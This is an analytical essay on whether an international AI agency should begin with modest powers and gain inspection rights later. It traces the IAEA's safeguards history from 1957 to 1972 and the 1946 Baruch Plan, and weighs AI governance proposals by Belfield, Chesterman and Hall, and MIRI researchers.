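# Should an international AI agency start weak and gain verification powers over time?

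## What the IAEA could check, and when, from 1957 to 1972

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps states use nuclear energy peacefully and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It began work in 1957 with almost no ability to check anything, and it took about fifteen years to build the inspection system it is now known for. Some proposals for an international agency on artificial intelligence (AI) take that history as their model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*.

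An international AI agency with a modest start would promote, advise, set standards or share information, but could not inspect until it gained that power later. One with a strong start would bind its members to accept inspection from the first day. The IAEA is the usual precedent for a modest start, but it fits the definition badly because its founding text already provided for inspectors, even though it lacked nearly everything else it needed for verification in 1957.

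### Promotion and control in one agency

Verification means that an outside body uses records, instruments or inspections to check whether a state or company is keeping a commitment. Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection for nuclear material and facilities. The agency also does promotion, which means helping with reactors, fuel, training and the practical uses of radiation, and in the early years this was most of its work.

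The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (United Nations, 1957), the agency's founding text, sets out two tasks in Article II. The agency is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it gives does not further any military purpose.

A state that wanted uranium or a reactor through the IAEA for an individual project had to promise to keep it out of military use and let the agency check. The Statute also allowed states trading nuclear goods with each other to ask the IAEA to monitor their deal, and it allowed a state to volunteer its own facilities for checks. All three routes began with a request from the state, so the IAEA could not check a plant that a state had built by its own means and chose not to offer.

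The amount of checking therefore depended on the amount of promoting, and the promoting went badly. Supplier states, above all the United States, preferred bilateral agreements. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?*, David Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and then worked at the IAEA for more than two decades, gives two of the reasons: the agency had no effective safeguards system, and a bilateral deal let Washington choose its own partners. Euratom, the joint nuclear body of six Western European states, ran its own safeguards. Fischer writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that a 1958 US agreement with Euratom kept IAEA safeguards out of most of Western Europe until 1978. The Soviet Union sided with India and other critics of safeguards until June 1963, when it voted to extend them.

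The table shows what the IAEA could check at each date. A non-nuclear-weapon state is one that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Reprocessing means separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

| Date | What an inspector could do | Where | With whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1953: Eisenhower's speech | Nothing, as no agency existed | Nowhere | – |
| July 1957: Statute in force | Inspect in principle, but with no procedures | Nowhere yet | The state's, by separate agreement |
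| March 1959: Japan | Examine records, measure and sample uranium, test instruments | One research reactor and about three tonnes of uranium | Japan's, by agreement |
| January 1961: first general system | Audit, measure and sample, on up to six routine visits a year | Reactors under 100 megawatts of heat, their nuclear material, small research facilities | The state's, by agreement, and again for each inspector |
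| February 1964: first extension | The same, on up to twelve visits a year, with access at all times to the largest reactors | Reactors of any size | As in 1961 |
| 1965–1968: revised system | Similar checks under simpler rules | Also reprocessing plants (1966), then conversion and fuel fabrication plants (1968) | As in 1961 |
| March 1970: Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | Nothing new until a state concludes its own agreement | Eventually, all peaceful nuclear activities of non-nuclear-weapon members | Members commit themselves to conclude an agreement |
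| 1971–1972: comprehensive safeguards | Check the state's accounts with independent measurements, normally at agreed points | All nuclear material in peaceful use in the state | The state's, as the treaty requires, and again for each inspector |

### From the speech to the first case

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a much bolder agency than the one that emerged. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, its chief purpose was to reverse the arms race. The agency would draw down Soviet and American stocks of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a nuclear explosion, until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. In time it would also monitor a freeze on new production. Fischer writes that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind, and that by 1957 none of them was likely soon. Röhrlich describes the proposal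 as partly an effort to legitimise nuclear technology and turn public attention away from its military side.

The IAEA was what remained after the larger plan was abandoned. Nobody designed it as a small agency that would grow into a strong one. Eighty-one nations approved the Statute unanimously in October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

The commission that drafted the agency's first programme mentioned safeguards only in passing. Fischer explains that the West, the Soviet Union and several leading developing countries disagreed so much about what safeguards should cover that nobody could forecast the work. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the IAEA not set up a safeguards division for the time being. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that runs the agency between its annual conferences, rejected this by 17 votes to 6. A month later Roger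 Smith, a Canadian physicist, became the division's director and first member.

Japan then gave the IAEA a case for applying safeguards, because it wanted natural uranium for a research reactor, JRR-3. Canada gave the IAEA about three tonnes for free, and the IAEA sold the metal to Japan for $35.50 a kilogram. According to Fischer, Canada and Japan mainly wanted to put the safeguards provisions into practice and break a deadlock on the Board. In January 1959 the Board approved a one-off set of safeguards by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority describes the result as the world's first safeguards agreement.

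The written terms were strong. The Director General's letter to Japan, printed in the IAEA's *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium to Japan* (1959), gave agency representatives access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involved the material. They could take samples away for testing. Japan had to report the uranium's location twice a year and promptly report any incident in which more than 150 kilograms was lost. But the Director General added that the agency did not intend to send anyone until the reactor was about to start its first chain reaction.

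The IAEA apparently made no inspections under the Japanese agreement, which produced only correspondence over three years. In March 1962 the Director General wrote again to end the safeguards against diversion with immediate effect, in a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium to Japan* (1962). The Board had by then adopted general rules, and Japan's relevant stock of uranium was too small to trigger them. According to Fischer, the IAEA's first safeguards inspection took place in 1962 in Norway, where inspectors verified the design of a research reactor that produced practically no power.

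### The first rules and their widening

The Board approved those general rules on 31 January 1961, over Indian and Soviet opposition, and the IAEA published them as *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961). They applied to reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. They therefore covered research reactors and some small power plants, but not Tokai-1, the British-supplied power station then planned for Japan, which was rated at 585 megawatts.

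The agency examined the plant's design and agreed with the state on what records the operator would keep and what reports the state would send. Inspectors then visited to audit the books, measure and sample the material, and test the instruments. How often they came depended on how much plutonium or equivalent uranium the reactor used or could produce in a year. There were no routine visits for up to 1 kilogram and one for up to 5 kilograms. Each further 5 kilograms added another visit, to a maximum of six at 30 kilograms.

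The Board wanted enough visits to keep the possible measurement error between any two visits below 0.2 kilograms. But it defined that error as one standard deviation, and if measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, about a third are larger than one standard deviation.

The safeguards system had generous exemptions. A state could hold up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, or 200 grams of plutonium, before the agency applied safeguards to material it had supplied. Reactors under 3 megawatts could also be exempted, as long as the exempted reactors in any one state totaled no more than 6 megawatts. Mines and ore-processing plants were outside the system.

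The rules bound a state only after it signed a specific agreement that incorporated them. Even then, under the provisions in the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), the state could accept or refuse each inspector by name, so in effect it consented twice. It was entitled to a week's notice of a routine visit and 24 hours' notice when the agency was investigating an incident. It could also send its own escorts and choose the inspectors' point of entry and route. If a state kept refusing inspectors, the Director General could take the matter to the Board. Fischer reports that many governments were "taken aback, even shocked" at the thought of foreign officials entering their most advanced laboratories, and that they objected more strongly because the nuclear powers and most of industrial Europe were exempt.

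A few governments helped the system develop by volunteering to take part. In 1962 the agency reached agreements covering research reactors in Pakistan, Yugoslavia and the Congo, and the United States offered four of its own reactors so that the IAEA could test its procedures on different designs. In September 1963 the United States and Japan transferred to the IAEA the job of checking all American-supplied plants and fuel in Japan, including two large reactors.

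By then the inspectors needed rules for large reactors, and the Board adopted them in February 1964. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) extended the existing scale of visits to these reactors. At one visit for every 5 kilograms of plutonium a year, the scale reached twelve annual visits at about 60 kilograms. Above that, inspectors had access at all times. The agency could also ask for up to four progress reports a year while such a reactor was under construction.

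A clearer system replaced the 1961 text in September 1965. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) records that the Board then extended it to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to plants that convert nuclear material or make it into fuel in 1968. Reprocessing plants were especially hard to check because plutonium in liquid or powder form is difficult to measure accurately. In August and September 1967, ten inspectors tested the method at a plant in West Valley, New York, by following ten tons of used fuel through the process. They accounted for more than 99.7 per cent of the nuclear material, a good result for a first attempt.

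According to Fischer, the IAEA had safeguards agreements with 11 states in mid-1964, covering 36 reactors. By mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants. Only ten of the 78 reactors produced power, and the rest were for research.

| | 1965 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards budget | $354,000 | $1,272,000 |
| Regular budget of the IAEA | $7,938,000 | $12,250,000 |
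| Resources for technical assistance | $3,014,000 | $4,173,000 |
| Total staff | 648 | 1,081 |

Safeguards rose from about 4 to about 10 per cent of the regular budget, but technical assistance, much of it funded by members' voluntary contributions, remained more than three times as large as safeguards spending. Total staff grew from 424 in 1959 to 1,127 in 1972. These totals include scientists, clerks and all other staff, so they don't show how many were inspectors, but the IAEA did not hold its first training course for inspectors until 1969. Spending has since shifted so far toward safeguards that Iran's Foreign Ministry (2026) complained of a "hyperfocus on safeguards" that absorbs most of the regular budget.

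### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and comprehensive safeguards

Up to this point the IAEA checked individual items, such as a particular reactor or shipment of fuel. A state could have one plant under safeguards and another that no inspector ever saw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970, required its non-nuclear-weapon members not to acquire nuclear explosives. They also had to conclude agreements placing all their nuclear material in peaceful use, rather than individual items, under IAEA safeguards. This system is known as comprehensive safeguards.

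A committee open to all IAEA members met from June 1970 to March 1971 to work out what the Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards requirement meant in practice. The Board adopted the resulting model agreement that spring, and the IAEA issued a corrected reprint in June 1972 as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

The core of the model is bookkeeping. The state divides its nuclear industry into areas small enough for operators to measure everything that enters and leaves, and keeps accounts for each. The agency then looks at one quantity:

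*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and known losses) − stock actually found*

Some difference is normal because no measurement is exact, but a difference too large to be measurement error needs another explanation. Japan wanted the IAEA to verify only that the state was operating its controls, not what those controls had found. The United States, the Soviet Union and others insisted that the agency also make its own measurements, and Fischer records that they won.

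But the Euratom states secured two limits. Routine inspections would take place only at strategic points agreed in advance, and safeguards would apply to nuclear material and no longer to plant and equipment. Inside a facility, an inspector in 1972 therefore had narrower routine access than the Japanese letter of 1959 had promised. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed either the state's agreement or a finding by the Board that the inspection was urgent and essential. A state could also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion, under an arrangement with the agency. Inspectors normally went only to places that the state had declared, and the danger of this became clear when Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light in 1991.

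The fifteen years usually cited are the time it took to write the rules, and applying them took longer. The Board approved the first two agreements, with Finland and Austria, in June 1971, and Canada's took effect in February 1972, according to the IAEA's *Information Circulars*. But for the industrial countries that mattered most, agreements took effect only about twenty years after the agency was founded. The agreement covering West Germany and four other Euratom states took effect in February 1977, and Japan's in December of that year.

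### Five ways to be weak

People who call the early IAEA weak may mean that it lacked procedures for some types of plant, or that some states had not signed agreements with it. The Board could add a procedure by a vote, but it could not make a state sign an agreement.

The first possible weakness is in the legal mandate, meaning the tasks and powers that an agency's founding text and later decisions give it. The IAEA's mandate was stronger than its reputation suggests. In 1957 its Statute already included the power to inspect, though this went unused until members agreed to it. An AI agency whose charter allowed only research and advice would start with a weaker mandate.

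The IAEA's worst problem in the 1960s was coverage, meaning which states, sites and materials its mandate reached. The nuclear powers were outside the system, apart from a few plants they volunteered, and so was most of Western Europe. Even after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, states that stayed out of it, as India, Israel and Pakistan did, could lawfully keep plants without safeguards.

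An agency can also have full rights to enter a building but lack the tools to tell whether anything is wrong inside. The IAEA had no agreed procedures for large reactors until 1964 or for reprocessing plants until 1966, and plutonium remained difficult to measure accurately after that.

The early IAEA was short of money and staff, and its safeguards division at first consisted of one physicist. A lack of resources may be the easiest weakness to fix when members want to. The safeguards budget more than tripled in the five years to 1970.

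The consequences for violators changed least. The IAEA's 1968 rules covered non-compliance in a single sentence that referred back to the Statute. Under the Statute, the Board could report a state to the UN Security Council, cut off assistance and suspend the privileges of membership. The 1971 model agreement made it easier to report a state, because the Board could do so when the agency was unable to verify that no diversion had taken place, even without proof of diversion. It added no heavier penalty, and governments still decided whether to do anything more.

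## The case for starting with a modest agency

Supporters of a modest AI agency argue that governments would agree to one soon, that its staff would learn while doing easier work, and that members would add powers as they came to want them. They are encouraged by the IAEA, which had a one-man safeguards division in 1958 and rules for comprehensive safeguards in 1971. They doubt that governments would agree to a strong agency at all. Their main evidence is that in 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

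### Belfield's five phases

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency with the same double task as the IAEA. It would promote frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and spread the benefits. It would also set standards for developing these models safely and monitor whether companies and states followed them. Belfield writes that the agency "could develop incrementally over time", as the IAEA did after its first rules for research reactors and small power plants. He sets out five phases:

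1. Government AI safety institutes, which test models for dangerous abilities, evaluate the models due in 2025. They measure, for example, how far a model helps someone to make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The results give governments evidence about how serious the risks are.
2. The institutes build up their international network. They share data and methods, exchange staff, run joint tests and tell each other when a company plans to start training a new model. If they agree on the best way to test for a particular danger, and their governments write it into national rules, they have in effect created an international standard.
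3. Governments agree on wider standards at the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. They decide which levels of risk call for action, and what the action should be. A permanent secretariat follows up on promises between summits.
4. Monitoring begins. The easiest check is whether companies have published the safety policies they promised, and whether the institutes' findings match those policies. Later come trials of remote monitoring, using cryptographic methods that do not reveal what a company's chips are computing.
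5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres on a trial basis. They might examine only a random selection of chips, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. This would limit what they learned about trade secrets.

Verification of any kind therefore starts in phase four, and physical inspection comes last. Belfield calls inspection "clearly a long-term goal" and sets no date for it. He thinks the most likely members are the United States and its allies, without China. He would back the agency with a separate agreement on access to advanced chips.

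Some of what Belfield assumed in September 2024 has held. GPT-5 and Claude 4, two of the models he expected the institutes to test, came out in 2025, and the American and British institutes tested Claude Opus 4 before its release. Chesterman and Hall (2026) report in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that the network of institutes is still developing shared methods, now as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They also say that a few firms dominate the market, which fits Belfield's expectation that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies.

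Two of Belfield's other assumptions have held up less well. Belfield expected national rules to converge, partly because several governments had set similar thresholds for extra scrutiny, at around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked the American order containing that threshold, and Chesterman and Hall find the major jurisdictions "moving in different directions". Belfield also expected a big jump to a new generation of models only every one to two years, which would keep monitoring cheap. But OpenAI alone released GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 within six months in 2025.

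Belfield's most important assumption is that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. By his figures, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's did and draw five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors would have little trouble finding a site like that. But he accepts that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such places unnecessary.

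### Starting without the United States and China

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist in Southampton, worked on the UN's advisory body on AI. They published their proposal on 6 July 2026, as governments gathered in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The proposed agency would maintain a shared body of evidence about AI and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also help governments build the capacity to regulate and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model, and the proposal does not mention inspections.

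Chesterman and Hall don't want to wait for a universal treaty because they think insisting on unanimity would lead to "paralysis". Willing governments could start the agency with scientific bodies, companies and civil society groups, and it would gain legitimacy over time. Their candidates include Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but think neither should be able to "hold the entire process hostage at the outset".

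Chesterman had already concluded in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that there was politically "no appetite" for anything nearly as elaborate as the IAEA for AI. The coalition is a way to create an agency within that limit. It would be useful even if it never inspected anyone, because most states can't regulate frontier AI by themselves. Chesterman and Hall expect many of them simply to import rules and tools they had no say in designing.

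Whether the agency can gain powers later depends partly on who its members are. Belfield's agency would include the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, and its members would control the supply of advanced chips. A coalition of middle powers could develop tests and train staff, but it could not inspect data centres in the United States or China. Chesterman and Hall insist that voluntary commitments cannot substitute for public authority, yet their agency would at first have little authority over the companies that worry them most.

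### How a small agency would grow

Most simply, states join a modest agency because membership requires little of them. A government that would refuse foreign inspectors may still send scientists to a joint testing programme, and once it has joined, it has a stake in how the agency develops.

Another way to ask less of governments is to limit the agency's subject. Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would confine the organisation to catastrophic risks. It would leave out privacy, bias and market regulation, because governments disagree about them too much, but could add branches for them later. Within its narrow subject, the organisation would have real power from the start. It would license the developer-run online interfaces through which most customers reach powerful models, and could withdraw a violator's access.

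The agency's staff gain expertise while members get used to it. *Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson, 2023) argues that the IAEA succeeded largely because it had a "grace period" to develop its skills and legitimacy. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, they write, the IAEA "was ready to safeguard it".

That is a generous reading, because governments had yet to negotiate the model agreement for comprehensive safeguards. Still, a brand-new agency would have had much more left to do. AI poses a further difficulty because the early work differs from the later work. People who test models for dangerous abilities learn what to worry about, but they don't necessarily learn how to tell whether a data centre is running an undeclared training job.

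Routine contact is also supposed to build trust. Officials who run joint tests and exchange staff learn which counterparts are reliable, and governments may come to see the agency as fair. Backovsky and Bryson attribute much of the IAEA's reputation to a staff insulated from politics. In 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the agency's inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, contradicting the United States' position.

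But contact can also amount to very little. Bryson was one of the first experts nominated to the Global Partnership on AI, which was launched in 2020. Its terms of reference kept it from developing norms, and its steering committee took this to mean that the experts could not study governance at all. In most countries, the experts had little contact with the governments that had nominated them. Backovsky and Bryson conclude that an AI agency needs technical and political functions in the same organization, as the IAEA has.

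Belfield relies most on governments' desire for assurance. A government that imposes costly rules on its own companies wants to know that other governments are doing the same, since otherwise foreign companies gain an advantage by cutting corners. It therefore has a selfish reason to ask for monitoring and to accept monitoring at home in return. Companies push for this too, because they don't want to report the same facts in a dozen formats or repeat the same tests for every regulator.

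The nuclear record gives this idea some support. Governments in the 1960s resented inspection more because the nuclear powers and most of industrial Europe were exempt. But the mechanism works only where governments have rules to protect. A government that asks little of its companies loses little when a rival does the same, so the failure of national rules to converge since 2024 is a serious problem for Belfield's plan.

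Finally, an agency that already exists can take on new powers when a crisis makes governments willing to grant them. According to Backovsky and Bryson, China's first nuclear test in 1964 added to alarm about the spread of nuclear weapons and helped bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA already existed, so it could take on the job of verifying compliance. Chesterman and Hall expect the first AI crisis to be something like a cyberattack, a financial shock or a biological incident, and they think it will be too late to start building institutions then.

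Backovsky and Bryson concede that the world cannot wait twelve years for a system to control AI, and they treat this as a reason to hurry. If an agency needs several years to mature, each year of delay in founding it also delays when it can do serious work. But this is also true of a strong agency, so the point favours a modest one only if governments would found it sooner.

### The Baruch Plan

Supporters cite the first attempt to control nuclear technology as evidence that they would. In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, reported in March that inspection would not be enough. It proposed that an international authority own the world's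 uranium and run every dangerous plant.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the Commission, hardened this proposal and presented it on 14 June. According to the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would:

- own or manage all atomic activities that could endanger world security
- inspect and license all the others, with free access for its staff
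- have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives
- survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks.

Violators would face swift punishment, which no great power could veto in the Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

Even this plan would have come into effect in stages, but its charter would have fixed the stages in advance, or at least the means of moving from one to the next. Under Belfield's plan, members would instead decide as they went along whether to allow remote monitoring and then inspections.

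The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and the veto would stay. Moscow disliked the American plan for three reasons, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). The early survey would reveal Soviet uranium and facilities while the United States kept its bombs, so Washington could collect the information and then abandon the process. Inspection could also show an attacker what to bomb. Finally, Moscow expected Americans to dominate any such authority.

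Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium supplies. The United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

The Soviet position softened during the autumn, at least on paper. Documents from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. When the Commission met on 30 December, Gromyko accepted that these bodies could decide by majority, but he would not give up the veto over punishment. A cable sent the same day by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), lists two more objections: Gromyko wanted the whole system placed under the Security Council, and he wanted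 the ban on weapons to come first. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, therefore oversimplified in calling the veto the only major point of divergence.

The Commission adopted its report, including Baruch's ban on the veto, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. On 22 June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution on the Commission's work, which had nine votes in favor and two against (U.S. Department of State, 1948). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The IAEA opened eight years later with far weaker powers than Baruch had wanted.

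Supporters of a modest start conclude that the humble plan produced an agency while the ambitious one produced nothing. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies this lesson to AI, suggesting that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the 43 works reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), argue that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Beijing could easily see a strong AI agency as such a plan if Washington designed it while American companies were ahead.

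### What one refusal can prove

Zaidi and Dafoe warn, however, that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed its outcome. They advise readers to study how the people involved made their decisions, and not to treat the outcome as the main evidence.

They also judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. This weakens the case for a modest start. If Stalin would have refused any plan that stopped his bomb, his refusal of Baruch's plan is little evidence that the plan was too strong. He might have signed a weaker plan, but only one that left alone the programme it needed to control.

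Baruch also asked for much more than inspection. He wanted an international body to run the most important parts of a national industry, with punishments that no great power could veto. An AI agency whose members only had to admit inspectors would also be a strong start, but would ask far less of them. By the end of 1946 the Soviet Union had accepted international inspection in principle, though this may have been for show. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Wilson Center cautions that his attention to the talks doesn't mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

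A different design might have done slightly better. Summerscales (*The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026) writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which relied more on cooperation and less on immediate punishment. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved international control. They think success would have required a radically different situation, such as equal military power on both sides or much less conflict over Europe and Asia.

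Today's rivalries differ from the one in 1946 in some ways that make agreement easier and others that make it harder. Zaidi and Dafoe think the great powers now know more about each other and have less incompatible economic systems than they did then. On the other hand, private companies develop most AI, governments have more trouble verifying what a rival is doing with it, and no AI disaster has shown the danger as plainly as Hiroshima did.

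One obstacle from 1946 still applies. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose secrets that the other needs to keep, in data centres as much as in uranium mines. Starting with a modest agency only postpones this problem until the agency first asks to inspect, and supporters have to hope that expertise and trust will have made it easier to solve by then. The Baruch Plan is good evidence that a rival will reject an agency that seems to lock in the rival's disadvantage, but not that it will reject every agency with the power to inspect.

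### What has to be true

The case for a modest start depends on six premises, each of which evidence could support or undermine.

1. Governments would found a modest agency soon, but would not found a strong one. If they would accept inspection now, starting without it wastes time. If they would refuse even an advisory agency, a modest start has lost its main advantage.
2. The states where the leading developers work would join before inspection became necessary. Otherwise the agency could become expert and respected without ever reaching the most important sites.
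3. International bodies founded without the power to inspect gain it reasonably often. The IAEA can't establish this alone, because its Statute provided for inspectors from the beginning.
4. Inspection would be technically possible by the time members wanted it, and the agency's early work would have prepared its staff to do it. This is much more likely if frontier AI continues to need very large and visible data centres.
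5. The agency would grow faster than the danger. The IAEA needed about twenty years to bring West Germany and Japan under comprehensive safeguards. If the most dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, an AI agency would have to develop several times as fast.
6. Founding a modest agency would not make a strong one less likely. This premise fails if entrenchment sets in, with members and staff adapting to the agency's early limits until those limits become hard to remove. It also fails if governments use a weak agency as an excuse to do nothing more.

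## The case against: too little time, and weakness that lasts

Critics of starting with a weak agency make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The time argument is that dangerous AI may arrive before an agency that gains powers gradually can verify anything. The entrenchment argument is that an agency founded without the power to inspect will probably never get it, however long it has.

Either objection can be right without the other. An agency might gain powers steadily, as the IAEA did, and still get them ten years too late. Or AI might develop slowly, but the agency might still do nothing but publish guidance after forty years. The remedies differ too. If time is the only problem, governments should found an agency quickly and push it to grow faster. If the only problem is that a weak agency would stay weak, they can go slowly, as long as the charter already contains the powers the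 agency will need.

### The time argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its staff have made the time argument in most detail, in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also warn that the chance to impose effective controls could disappear within a few years. As premises, the argument runs:

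1. AI systems that could cause a catastrophe may arrive within a few years.
2. An agency that starts without inspection would need longer than that to gain the power to inspect and learn to use it.
3. Some of the harm would be permanent, so the agency could not learn from its first serious failure.
4. Each year of delay makes checking harder.

Therefore, governments that want outside checks on AI development should bind themselves to inspection from the start.

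The first premise requires only a real possibility, not a confident forecast. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from a single case, the IAEA.

AI is supposed to differ most from nuclear weapons on the third premise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement on superintelligence could not survive even one such exception. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (June 2023), Afina and Lewis questioned whether the danger is of this kind. They saw no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI, and thought the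 fear of one was distracting people from harms already under way.

But the premise can be true without extinction. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using the open models already in circulation. If someone published a model that was very good at designing biological weapons, an agency that arrived a year later would need far more intrusive checks, because it would have to control who ran the model as well as who trained new ones.

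The fourth premise, the most distinctive, describes a problem the IAEA never faced. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, and with the same length of training, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and about 15 in eight. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did not fall at a similar rate while the IAEA's Board of Governors debated procedures.

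This applies only to a fixed level of ability, though. Developers have mostly used better algorithms to build more capable models, and they have also kept using more chips. An agency that gained inspectors late could therefore still find the largest projects. But it could no longer find developers a few years behind them, which is a serious failure if models at that level are already dangerous.

Delay also makes inspections politically harder to agree on. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state-run AI facilities exist yet, but they expect governments to want them as the military value of AI becomes clearer. A government that already has a secret data centre has much more to lose from signing an inspection agreement.

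Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that a strong agency be ready before a modest one could gain the same powers, which is far from certain.

### Why early limits might stick

An early choice can make later alternatives harder to adopt because people have arranged their affairs around it, which political scientists call path dependence. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas connects this to the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well. By the time people do, the technology is widely used and powerful groups have a stake in how it is used. Maas's *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) concludes that the first structure of AI governance may matter a great deal, since it is not always easy to amend later.

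One reason weakness can last is that members can often block changes. A state that dislikes inspection has little to fear from joining an agency that can't inspect, and once it joins, it has a say in whether the agency gains that power. Other states, which could have founded the agency without it, then have to win it over or leave and start again. How much this matters depends on the voting rules. The IAEA's Board could adopt its first safeguards rules in 1961 over Soviet and Indian opposition because it decided by vote. Under a consensus rule, either country could have blocked them.

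Light oversight also creates groups that want it to stay light. Companies plan data centres and product releases around the existing rules, so changing the rules costs them more each year. Governments with successful AI companies share their interest in keeping oversight light. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, think an AI body modelled on the IAEA would run a higher risk of capture by industry than the IAEA did, because large technology companies have strong commercial reasons to shape it. They also describe the Partnership on AI, which technology companies, academics and civil society groups founded in 2016 to develop guidance. The digital rights organisation Access Now resigned in 2020 because it had concluded that the partnership had failed to influence its member companies. A voluntary partnership is only a loose parallel for an agency of governments, and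 companies would presumably lobby a strong agency even harder than a weak one. But a strong agency would begin with its powers in place, so companies would have to get them removed.

Staff and budgets can have the same effect. An agency hires people for the work it does first. If it begins by training officials and spreading the benefits of AI, its managers will have made their careers in those programmes, and the countries that receive the help will defend the programmes. Any money for inspectors then looks like money taken from that work. The early IAEA had this problem, but its safeguards budget still grew quickly, so starting with promotion does not rule out change.

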